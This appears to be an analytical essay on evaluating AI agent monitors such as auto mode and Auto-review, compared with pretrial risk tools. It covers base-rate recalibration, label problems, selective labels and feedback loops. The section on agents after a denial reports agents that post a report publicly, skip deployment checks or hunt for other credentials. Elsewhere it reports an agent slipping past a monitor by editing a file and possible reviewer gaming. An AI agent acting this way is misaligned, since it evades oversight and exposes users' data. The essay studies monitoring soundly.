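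AlignmentCheck, a prompted language model not trained on either benchmark, kept its ranking ability on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.930. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that judging an action against the user's request may be closer to the real question than recognising patterns of tool use, but their design can't show this. Auto mode and Auto-review also judge actions this way, which is some reason to hope they would work better with new tools than a trained detector, but Ji and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that. AlignmentCheck also depends on information about what the tools do. With the Llama model, its AUC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765 when the researchers hid every tool name.

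### Recalibrating to a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple. Divide the odds by the old base-rate odds and multiply by the new ones:

new odds = old odds × [new p/(1 − new p)] ÷ [old p/(1 − old p)]

Suppose a monitor gives an action a score of 0.9, and the score is calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the action is harmful, and the base-rate odds in the test set are 1 to 1. If the base rate is instead 1%, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the action's odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. An action would need a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance of being harmful at that base rate. An operator who blocks everything above 0.5, assuming those actions are more likely than not to be harmful, would block some with only about a 1% chance of being harmful.

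The correction assumes that harmful and harmless actions each get the same spread of scores as before. This assumption fails for Static-99R, because the gap between routine and high-risk samples disappears at high scores. It also fails for the detector applied to unfamiliar tools, because its scores for harmless sessions rose sharply.

The operator also needs to know the new base rate. Without labels, the only clue is how often the monitor flags something. If recall r and the false positive rate f are unchanged, the share of actions flagged is pr + (1 − p)f, which gives

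p = (share flagged − f)/(r − f)

A monitor with auto mode's published rates, a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, might flag 0.5% of a new team's actions. The formula then gives a base rate of 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. But if the team's unusual work has raised the false positive rate to 0.5%, the correct estimate is zero. When harm is rare, a small change in the false positive rate can't be distinguished from a change in the base rate using the flag rate alone.

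Abbasi and colleagues tried another method that needs no labels. They took 200 sessions from an unfamiliar field, such as banking or medicine, and moved the threshold until the detector raised alerts as often as it had before. For the detector that combined behaviour and tool counts, this reduced the average false positive rate to between 0.217 and 0.312, from as much as 0.722 in one field. For the detector that read sequences, recall fell to between 12% and 27%, assuming 2% of the new sessions were attacks. The method controls how many alerts an analyst has to read, but it can't make the detector flag the right sessions.

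A team that adopts a monitor can soon check whether it raises too many false alarms, but may wait a long time to learn whether it misses too many harmful actions. If the monitor flags 40 harmless actions out of 10,000, someone can review its flags in an afternoon and estimate the local false positive rate fairly well, because nearly all of the 10,000 are harmless. Estimating the local miss rate requires finding harmful actions among the thousands that the monitor allowed.

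### New versions

A monitor can change even when its setting stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's exact prompt on two language models and applied the same rule for raising a flag.

| Harmless sessions flagged | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| AgentDrift | 22.1% | 31.3% |

Claude raised far fewer false alarms than the other model on one benchmark but more on the second, although the two models' AUCs on AgentDojo were almost equal (0.930 and 0.934). Random variation between runs can't explain this, since each model gave the same verdict 97% of the time when the researchers repeated 500 of its judgements. Switching to a newer model might therefore reduce false alarms for one team and increase them for another. The same product can also run on different models. *Shall We Approve?* ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the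 monitor, so its results may not match those of auto mode with a Claude model.

A new agent also calls for a check, even if the monitor stays the same. The new agent may do harmful things more or less often, which changes the base rate, or it may do them differently. The agent in Ji and colleagues' test avoided the monitor without any apparent intention to, because editing a file was the easiest way to finish the job. A more resourceful agent might find more such routes without changing the monitor's error rates on the actions it reviews.

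Rerunning a full validation for every release takes a lot of work, but comparing two versions of a monitor takes less. An operator can run both versions on the same actions and label only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 10,000 actions, those 60 account for the entire difference in misses and false alarms. The comparison doesn't reveal harmful actions that both versions allow, so it can show that the new monitor is better than the old one but not that it is good. Labeling the 60 actions also requires someone to decide what each command would have done if it had run.

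## How can anyone tell whether a flag was right?

Ordinary records can't show whether most flags were right. Validation studies of risk tools usually count arrests or convictions instead of crimes, and tests of monitors often count actions that somebody objected to instead of harmful actions. When people act on a flag, the records also can't show what would have happened otherwise, because a person in jail can't reoffend outside and a blocked command never runs. Operators of monitors can make up for these missing outcomes in ways that courts can't, but the two companies' published accounts describe only some of those ways.

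### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Suppose courts in two cities each release 1,000 people, and 400 in each city go on to commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first city and a quarter in the second, so 200 and 100 people have a new arrest. A tool built on these arrest records would estimate an average risk of 20% in the first city and 10% in the second. A validation study using the same kind of records would find the tool perfectly calibrated, even though the true risk is 40% in both cities.

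Measured precision is also unreliable. A correct flag counts as a false positive when the police never find out about the person's crime, and a wrong flag counts as correct when they arrest an innocent person who was flagged.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this matters for four scores in current use, two of them from the PSA. Using a sample of 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, they compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range, which looks like a small bias.

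The researchers then tried to match people on crimes instead of arrests. In national surveys, people report their own drug offences and drunk driving, and victims report other crimes. The researchers used these reports to get a rough arrest rate for each type of offence and each group. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimated number of crimes. For example, 100 arrests at an arrest rate of 20% imply 500 crimes, 400 of them without an arrest. The researchers assigned the crimes without an arrest to people in the sample and matched them again. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11% of the range, and for the PSA's new-arrest score it rose from 1.1 to 7.1%. Among people with similar estimated offending, Black people tended to have longer arrest records, and the tools score people partly on those records.

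The crimes are simulated, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Nobody knows who committed the unrecorded offences, and the survey rates are national while the arrests come from one county. The main estimate also assumes that people with an arrest record committed all of the estimated crimes. But when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions, the gap between Black and white people stayed much larger than the gap based on arrests alone. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, for whom the surveys had less data.

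Bias in arrest data can run in either direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates for violent crime differ widely by offence and place, and are generally higher for white offenders in cases of assault and robbery. It also warns that tools may severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders. A court therefore can't correct for this bias by lowering one group's scores by a fixed amount.

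### Who decides that an agent's action was harmful?

No police force or court records the harm that agents do, so developers rely on users' refusals, later reports, human annotators or other models.

Anthropic found auto mode's 52 overeager actions through employees' refusals and later reports. A refusal is imperfect evidence of danger, since a user might refuse a harmless command because the plan has changed. Approval is even weaker evidence of safety, since users approve more than 90% of prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 real tool calls behind its false positive rate were harmless. If it assumed they were, any dangerous action the monitor correctly blocked would count as a false alarm. The reported rate of 0.4% represents about 40 blocks, so if ten of those were correct, the true rate would be about 0.3%.

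Labels are hardest to assign when they depend on what the user consented to. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's earlier history. Anthropic counts it as a miss if the monitor allows this, because the user never mentioned force-pushing. Some developers would agree, but others would consider force-pushing a normal part of cleaning up. In another example, the user approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor wrongly treats that approval as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This may be because users disagree about what such requests allow, in which case no instructions could satisfy all of them.

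Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, but a higher rate isn't necessarily better. A monitor that approved everything would score 100%. The 0.9% that Auto-review refused could be false alarms, or they could include dangerous requests that users had approved without reading.

Careful annotators also disagree. In *PreAct-Bench*, agreement averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.54 for academic cases to 0.36 for cybersecurity, although the cybersecurity annotators had a background in the field. Average agreement rose to 0.62 when the researchers included the benchmark's own labels in the comparison, which they interpret as confirmation that the labels are valid. We would also expect this increase if annotators make separate mistakes about questions that have a right answer, because they will then agree with the answer more often than with each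 other. *PreAct-Bench* has right answers because its invented sequences are honest or dishonest by design. In a real session, nobody has written the answer in advance, so an evaluator has only the conflicting opinions.

When harm is rare, even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort an estimate of the miss rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a reviewer finds all ten but also labels 1% of the harmless actions as harmful, for a total of about 110. A perfect monitor would block only the ten harmful actions, so its miss rate measured against the reviewer's labels would be 91%. A monitor that made the same mistakes as the reviewer, perhaps because both were versions of one model, would appear to make no errors, although about 100 of its 110 blocks would be wrong.

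### Outcomes that never happen

Even perfect labels would cover only the events that took place. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The decisions that an evaluator wants to assess cause the missing outcomes, so the remaining cases aren't a random sample.

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. For each case, let Y(0) be 1 if harm would occur were the court to release the person or the monitor to allow the action, and 0 if not. Let Y(1) be defined the same way for detaining the person or blocking the action. Whether a flag was right depends on Y(0), but anyone who acts on the flag sees only Y(1).

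Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 defendants. The court detains all 200 and releases the other 800, of whom 80 reoffend. The tool was right about 720 of the 800 people whose outcomes are known, or 90%. Either a useful tool or a useless one could have produced this record, because we don't know how many of the 200 detained defendants would have reoffended if released.

| | Useful tool | Useless tool |
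|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who would have reoffended | 120 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Unflagged people who reoffended | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Precision | 60% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 80% |
| Correct among all 1,000 people | 84% | 74% |
| Correct among known outcomes | 90% | 90% |

The useless tool does no better than choosing people at random, since 10% of both the flagged and the unflagged group would reoffend. It looks accurate only because the 180 people it flagged wrongly are in jail, where nobody can see that they wouldn't have reoffended. The number of reoffenders would still fall from 100 to 80 after the court adopted the tool, because the court would be holding a fifth of all defendants. Similarly, a company that sees less damage after installing a monitor can't conclude that most of the monitor's blocks were correct.

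Courts release some of the people a tool flags, but judges don't choose them at random. A judge might release a flagged defendant because a relative offered at the hearing to drive him to his next court date. If he then appears, that is little evidence that flagged defendants without such help would appear too. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations can mislead if they ignore facts that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome but weren't recorded in the data.

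Bail makes it even harder to tell whether a flag was right. People who can pay bail go free with a financial reason to return to court, while those who can't pay may stay in jail (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives counts for 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. New violent criminal activity followed in 29 of the 481 cases in which the judge required cash bail (6.0%) and 80 of the 1,410 in which the defendant only had to sign a promise to return (5.7%). These rates could be similar because the judge's choices had little to do with the risk of violence, or because the judge required bail from more dangerous people and bail prevented some of the violence by keeping them in jail.

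### Learning from lenient judges

One remedy relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. A researcher can use the tool to pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to detain. If six of those ten missed court, detaining them would have left 80 people released, of whom 12 missed court, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. The researcher knows what happened to all ten because the lenient judge released them. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction because it shrinks the released group.

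*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases went mostly to whichever judge was working that day, so judges in the same court heard similar cases. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the most lenient fifth of judges still had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

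The stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth did, and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. By jailing the people with the highest predicted risk first, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points. If it had raised the rate by the full 13.0 points, it could have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. This is strong evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judges did, because the comparison uses the real outcomes of people whom judges released.

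The study also estimates that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. These estimates are less secure because they involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The results were broadly similar under quite extreme assumptions about what judges might have known, which makes a large error less likely but doesn't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

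Comparing lenient and strict judges can test a proposal to detain more people, but not a proposal to release people whom even lenient judges detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the law may make some defendants ineligible for bail, so no judge's record shows what happens when they are released. It proposes using judges' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. If judges consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant, the tool learns to treat such defendants as dangerous. This may be a sensible way to train a tool, but it can't show whether the judges were right.

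A monitor normally applies the same rules to every action, so researchers can't compare it with a more lenient one. The Public Safety Assessment has a similar limitation. Its formula is fixed, so defendants with the same relevant facts always get the same recommendation, and researchers can't see what would have happened after a different one.

Auto mode has something like a strict and a lenient judge, although no source makes the comparison. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage then releases nearly all of them. The released actions run, so an operator could review what they did. This review would also be an efficient way to find misses. On the 52 overeager actions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full monitor missed 17%, so the first stage had flagged about 60% of the actions that the full monitor missed. If ordinary use is similar, an operator could find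 about 60% of the misses by reviewing about 8% of the actions that the monitor checks. The review would provide no information about the actions that both stages block.

### Bounds and hidden scores

Without variation between judges, researchers can still calculate the best and worst cases. In the example of the 1,000 defendants, between 0 and 200 of the flagged people would have reoffended. The tool was therefore right for between 72% and 92% of all defendants, but its precision could be anything from 0 to 100%.

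D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. If an algorithm rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, the repayment record showed which of them was right. If the algorithm accepted someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no record. Only the second kind of disagreement creates uncertainty. Each such case is either a default that the algorithm would have caused or a good borrower whom the officer turned away. If turning away a good borrower is ℓ times as bad as a default, the uncertainty in the difference between the average losses of the officer and the algorithm is

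(1 + ℓ) × the share of cases that the officer rejected and the algorithm would accept

For a monitor, this share is tiny. Auto-review denied 7 of 720 requests. Suppose a new monitor would allow all seven, and a wrong block is as bad as a missed harm. The difference between the two monitors' average losses is then uncertain by only 2 × 7/720, or about 0.02 per request. But those seven requests may account for nearly all the harm there was to catch, so we can tell almost nothing from these bounds about whether the new monitor is better or far worse.

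Another approach is to randomise whether the judge sees the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that this reveals whether the score reduces errors, even though nobody can count the errors in either group. The reasoning is simple if we treat the decision as a choice between release and detention. Let p be the share of defendants who would reoffend if released, d the share the judge detains, and m the share whom the judge releases and who then reoffend. Detention prevents p − m of the offences, so the share of people the judge detains needlessly is

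d − (p − m) = d − p + m

Nobody knows p, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group from the other:

change in needless detentions = change in d + change in m

Suppose judges without the score detain 30% of defendants, and 12% of all defendants are released and reoffend. With the score, the figures are 28% and 11%. Needless detentions have fallen by 3 percentage points and missed offences by 1 point, although we still don't know how many detentions were needless to begin with.

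The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so it fails if the judge tells a defendant about a high score and the defendant then behaves differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the design to test the PSA in Dane County and found no significant improvement in the judge's bail decisions. They could only put bounds on how the PSA would have done by itself, because the PSA alone did not decide bail for any group of defendants.

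More elaborate statistics still require assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only bounds when judges act on facts that aren't in the data. It gets an exact answer only by assuming that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of release.

An operator could randomise in a similar way by sending some sessions to one monitor and some to another. The same formula would apply, with blocks in place of detentions. Randomising whole sessions would be better than randomising single actions, because a blocked agent tries something else, which changes the actions that follow. But the trial would have to be very large. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions lets through about 17 per million actions, and one that misses 10% lets through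 about 10. Chance could easily produce that difference, even after each monitor had checked a million actions.

### Tests that courts can't run

D'Amour notes that researchers can rerun an algorithm on old cases, but a person who has already decided a case can't decide it afresh. Researchers who study monitors can sometimes rerun the agent's action too.

An operator can run the blocked command in an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. If the command deletes only temporary files, the block was probably a false alarm. A court can't run a similar test to find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

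Replaying a flagged action in a sandbox works well for deleting files or changing a test database. It is much harder for a command that sends an email, pays a supplier or calls an outside service, since the sandbox must either fake the reply or let the action have real effects. The sandbox may also hide the damage if it lacks the real data or passwords. Replay can show that a force-push would erase three days of a colleague's work, but not whether the user had agreed to that. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined depended on consent, so replay would not settle many of the hardest cases.

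A monitor can run silently, recording a verdict on every action without blocking any. The flagged actions still run, so the operator can check whether they cause harm. Courts can do only part of this. In the Dane County trial, researchers calculated PSA risk scores for every case and withheld them from the judge in about half. But the judge still required bail from some defendants, and those decisions affected which outcomes researchers could observe.

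Silent running lets dangerous actions through, so it is easiest to justify where agents already work without a monitor. If a person approves each action instead, nobody sees what the refused actions would have done. Some harm also goes unnoticed for months, such as a leaked password that nobody has used yet. Both companies have done something similar to silent running by testing their monitors on recorded actions. Most of the requests behind Auto-review's 99.1% presumably ran, so an investigator could have checked what they did.

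**Planted cases.** Planting known dangerous actions is the most common of the four methods, and both companies use it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few examples of the many rare ways an agent could do damage. The developer knows in advance which planted actions are meant to be dangerous, so the missing outcomes don't matter. But planted cases measure misses only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant, and they can't show whether the monitor was right to block a particular real command.

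The operator can estimate how often flags are right by letting a random sample of flagged actions run. Suppose a monitor flags 4,000 low-stakes actions in a month, such as edits to files with a recent backup, and the operator allows a random 5% of them. If 10 of those 200 turn out to be harmful, the precision for this kind of flag is about 5%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 9%. Because the sample is random, hidden differences between the actions that ran and those that didn't can't bias the estimate. Research on selective labels calls this exploration, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) contrasts it with work on existing data, where nobody can collect further labels.

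A court could hardly release people it considers dangerous at random, but randomly assigning cases to lenient and strict judges has a similar effect. An operator can reasonably let a random sample of flagged actions run only when little is at stake. The results from those actions don't carry over to flags on production databases or customer data, which may be right much more or less often. Users would also need to know that the monitor sometimes lets through an action it has flagged.

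Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published account of its monitor describes replaying blocked actions or letting a random sample of them run. OpenAI tracks how often users override a denial. An override shows that the user disagreed with the monitor, and if the action then runs, its effects become visible. But users choose which denials to override, just as judges choose which flagged defendants to release, and they have little reason to look at a denial if the agent has already found another way to do the task. A monitored agent's logs also reflect its adaptation to the monitor, so they may not show what it would do without one.

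An operator could randomly release some flagged actions that are low-stakes and reversible, and replay high-stakes ones on a copy of the system. If the monitor blocks a command to delete a production database, running the command on a copy would show what it deletes. Someone would still have to ask the user whether they wanted that data deleted.

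## Do the scores change the behaviour they score?

Acting on a risk score can change what the person does next, and researchers have measured this effect for pretrial detention. There is less evidence about monitors. Agents often find another way to proceed after a denial, and many users who tire of permission prompts loosen or switch off the checks, but the published data aren't enough to tell whether these responses raise or lower harm over time.

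### Predictions that move their target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This differs from the problem with jailed defendants and blocked commands, whose outcomes are missing. The bank can see whether the borrower defaults, but the result may not be what would have happened at a normal interest rate.

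Machine learning usually assumes that a model doesn't affect the data it will meet. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with settings θ, and evaluate the model on those data:

performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The model's settings determine both its predictions and the cases it makes predictions about. When the data change, operators commonly retrain, fitting a new model to the data that arose under the old one. The new model then changes the data again.

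Suppose an operator predicts what share of an agent's actions will be harmful and takes more care when the prediction is higher. With no precautions, 2% of actions would be harmful, and each predicted percentage point prevents half a point of harm:

harm rate = 2% − ½ × predicted rate

The operator starts with the old rate of 2% and retrains after each round.

| Round | Predicted rate | Harm rate that follows |
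|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.375% |
| Eventually | 1.33% | 1.33% |

The predictions settle where p = 2% − p/2, which gives p = 1.33%. Retraining then returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable, meaning it is optimal for the data it produces.

They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

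Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1 to guarantee convergence. In the example, ε is ½, so the error halves each round. If each percentage point of predicted risk led to a full point less harm, ε would be 1 and the predictions would alternate between 2% and 0% forever.

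A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If the formula still held at a prediction of 4%, that prediction would bring the harm rate down to zero. It would be wrong, but its average squared error would be about an eighth of the stable model's, because every action would turn out harmless. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must be close together under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example outside those conditions in which retraining settles on the worst possible model.

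The operator's response to predictions can also increase harm. Suppose the harm rate is 1% plus half the predicted rate. If the first prediction is 1%, retraining would raise it to 1.5%, then 1.75%, and it would eventually settle at 2%. The final model would be perfectly calibrated, although the response to its predictions would be causing half the harm. Good calibration after retraining therefore can't show that a tool is doing any good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence the outcome. Doctors who predict an illness hope to prevent it, and people who run monitors also hope to prevent the harm they predict.

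The theory also covers people who alter the facts a model uses, such as loan applicants who change how many credit lines they have. Defendants have little scope to do this with the PSA, because they can't change their age or past convictions.

### Four kinds of feedback in criminal justice

Studies of feedback in criminal justice describe several mechanisms, which differ in what changes and in how good the evidence is.

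| Mechanism | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining someone before trial | Their later arrests, convictions and employment | Measured, using differences between judges |
| Supervising someone closely | The share of their violations that officials find | An argument about how records arise |
| Sending patrols where police found crime before | Where police find crime next | Modelled and simulated |
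| Reforming the courts after training a tool | How often people miss court or reoffend | An argument, plus measurements of some reforms |

*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) compared lenient and strict judges in Philadelphia and Miami to estimate how detention affects defendants whom some judges would release and others would hold. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) gives figures from the version published in 2018, which covers more than 400,000 defendants. Detention reduced the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 18.9 percentage points but raised the chance of an arrest afterwards by 12.1 points. The study found no net effect on future crime.

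The PSA's prediction covers only the period until the case ends. A validation that stopped at the same point would include the fall in arrests but not the later rise. The researchers suggest that lost work may explain the rise. Detention reduced the chance of having a formal job three to four years after the bail hearing by 9.4 percentage points. These estimates apply only to defendants on whom judges would disagree, about 13% of the sample. Those defendants were more likely than others to face misdemeanour or nonviolent charges.

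Detention also raised the chance of a conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because more defendants pleaded guilty. The PSA adds points for prior convictions. If a high score leads a judge to detain someone who then pleads guilty, that person will score higher after the next arrest, even if their behaviour hasn't changed. This effect on later scores is an inference from the PSA's factors.

Results from other places are mixed. According to APPR's *Pretrial Detention* (2024), the early and late effects on arrests were also similar in size in New York. In Houston, detention for misdemeanours reduced new arrests only in the first 30 days. After 18 months, people who had been detained had 22.7% more new misdemeanour charges and 30.9% more new felony charges than those released. A Michigan study found that detaining young people led to 27% more rearrests by age 19. None of the studies in the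 review were experiments, so some of these differences could reflect facts about the defendants that aren't in the records.

**Supervision.** Closer supervision can increase recorded violations without changing behaviour. Suppose 30 of every 100 people on release break a condition, whatever their risk score. If officers check high scorers every week and low scorers only occasionally, they might find 20 of the 30 violations among high scorers but only 10 among low scorers. In the records, high scorers will appear to break conditions twice as often, and a tool trained on those records will learn the difference as if it were real. PATTERN is exposed to this problem because it counts a return to federal custody as reoffending, and a supervision violation can send someone back. The size of the effect depends on how many more violations officers find when they check more often, which can't be determined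 from the tool's own records.

Police departments have used software to decide where to send patrols, based partly on where earlier patrols found crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, each with its own colour. Each day, the officer goes to the area whose colour matches a ball drawn at random from the urn. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

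Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in a second. The second area gains balls slightly faster, so it gets more patrols, and those patrols find still more crime there. In the long run it gets every patrol, although it has only 52% of the crime. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn started with, and more data doesn't correct it.

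Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. If reports carry as much weight as police discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the second area 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. In their simulation of two Oakland neighbourhoods without residents' reports, every patrol eventually went to the neighbourhood with more drug use, which should have received 56.7%. This shows that a runaway loop is possible, but the simulation used estimates of drug use and no observations of actual patrols, so it can't establish that one occurred in Oakland.

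The proposed repair is to discount the crimes that patrols discover in an area in proportion to how often they go there. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the software would discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other.

Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, raise the problem of courts adopting risk assessment tools while reforming their practices. A tool trained on records from before a reform predicts behaviour under the old system. Suppose a court starts sending text reminders, and the share of people who miss hearings falls from 20% to 12%. The old tool will still predict 20%, and judges may detain people because it overstates their risk. In the data, this would look like performative prediction, because the tool becomes less accurate after the court adopts it. It isn't performative prediction in the strict sense, because the reform,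 rather than the score, changed people's behaviour.

Old records can also understate the risk. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme reduced hours in detention by 43% and raised the rate of missed hearings by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant change in new arrests. A tool trained on cases from before the programme would have predicted too few missed hearings.

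### What agents do after a denial

A monitor can change an agent's behaviour within seconds, because the agent learns of the denial and changes its next action. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. This is the best published sign that a monitor's feedback can help, but they don't explain how they judged whether a solution was acceptable. They also watch for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, but don't report how often these occur.

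An obstacle can also lead an agent to do something worse. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, so it tried again with an option that skipped the check. A third agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. No monitor had blocked these agents, but a monitor's denial can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Anthropic therefore sends each denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

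A monitor's error rate is harder to interpret when the agent keeps trying after a block. If a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions, and an agent makes three independent attempts to do the same damage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Auto mode limits the number of attempts by returning to the user after three blocks in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower if the monitor catches every version of the command, or higher if the agent happens on a version that the monitor misses. To measure this, operators need to let the agent respond to a block and then check whether the damage happened by any route. A test that presents each dangerous action only once can't do so.

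### Training agents on flagged actions

Developers would create a slower feedback loop if they trained new agents to avoid actions that monitors had flagged. Neither company describes such training in its account of its monitor, so the effects can only be inferred.

Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and the monitor blocks 83 and misses 17. The developer trains the next agent on the blocked actions, which eliminates 90% of the harmful actions that the monitor would block but none of those it would miss.

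| Per million actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 100 | 25.3 |
| Blocked | 83 | 8.3 |
| Missed | 17 | 17 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 67% |

After training, the agent attempts about three quarters fewer harmful actions, but just as many get past the monitor. The monitor hasn't changed, but the training has removed the cases that were easy to catch. The monitor's miss rate therefore rises from 17% to 67%, and its precision falls from about 2% to 0.2% if it still raises 4,000 false alarms. An operator looking at these figures might wrongly conclude that the monitor had deteriorated.

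The training might work better than this if the agent learned why deleting other people's files is wrong, because it might then also stop doing harm that the monitor misses. It might work worse if the agent learned only which forms of a harmful action get blocked, and switched to others. The number of blocks would fall in all three cases, so a fall is weak evidence that the agent has become safer.

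### Users who loosen the rules

Users can change what reaches a monitor more directly by no longer using it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

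If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as seems likely from the total, nearly everyone who wrote such a rule wrote a very broad one. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without its usual restrictions.

These users were reacting mainly to approval prompts, most of which they accepted anyway, so monitors may reduce the problem. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode, and Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules while it runs. But a monitor that blocks too much useful work could drive users away too.

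A threshold that looks better on a fixed test set can be worse once users have reacted to it. Suppose that 25% of sessions run without any check and that dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions. A monitor that catches 83% of dangerous actions in the checked sessions then catches 62% overall. Auto mode's first stage alone catches 93.4%, which would raise the total to 70% if nobody changed their settings. But it also blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. If the extra blocks led users to run more than a third of sessions unchecked, the stricter monitor would catch fewer dangerous actions overall than the lenient one does with 25% unchecked.

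Users may also give agents more to do when a monitor is watching. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and it promotes the mode for tasks that run for hours. If each pull request takes as many actions as before, the rate of harm per action would have to fall by about 20% to keep total harm the same. Auto mode's real effect could be smaller, since people who adopted it early may already have been more productive.

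Attackers adapt as well, so a monitor that stays the same is likely to miss more of their attempts over time.

### Which data would show the effect?

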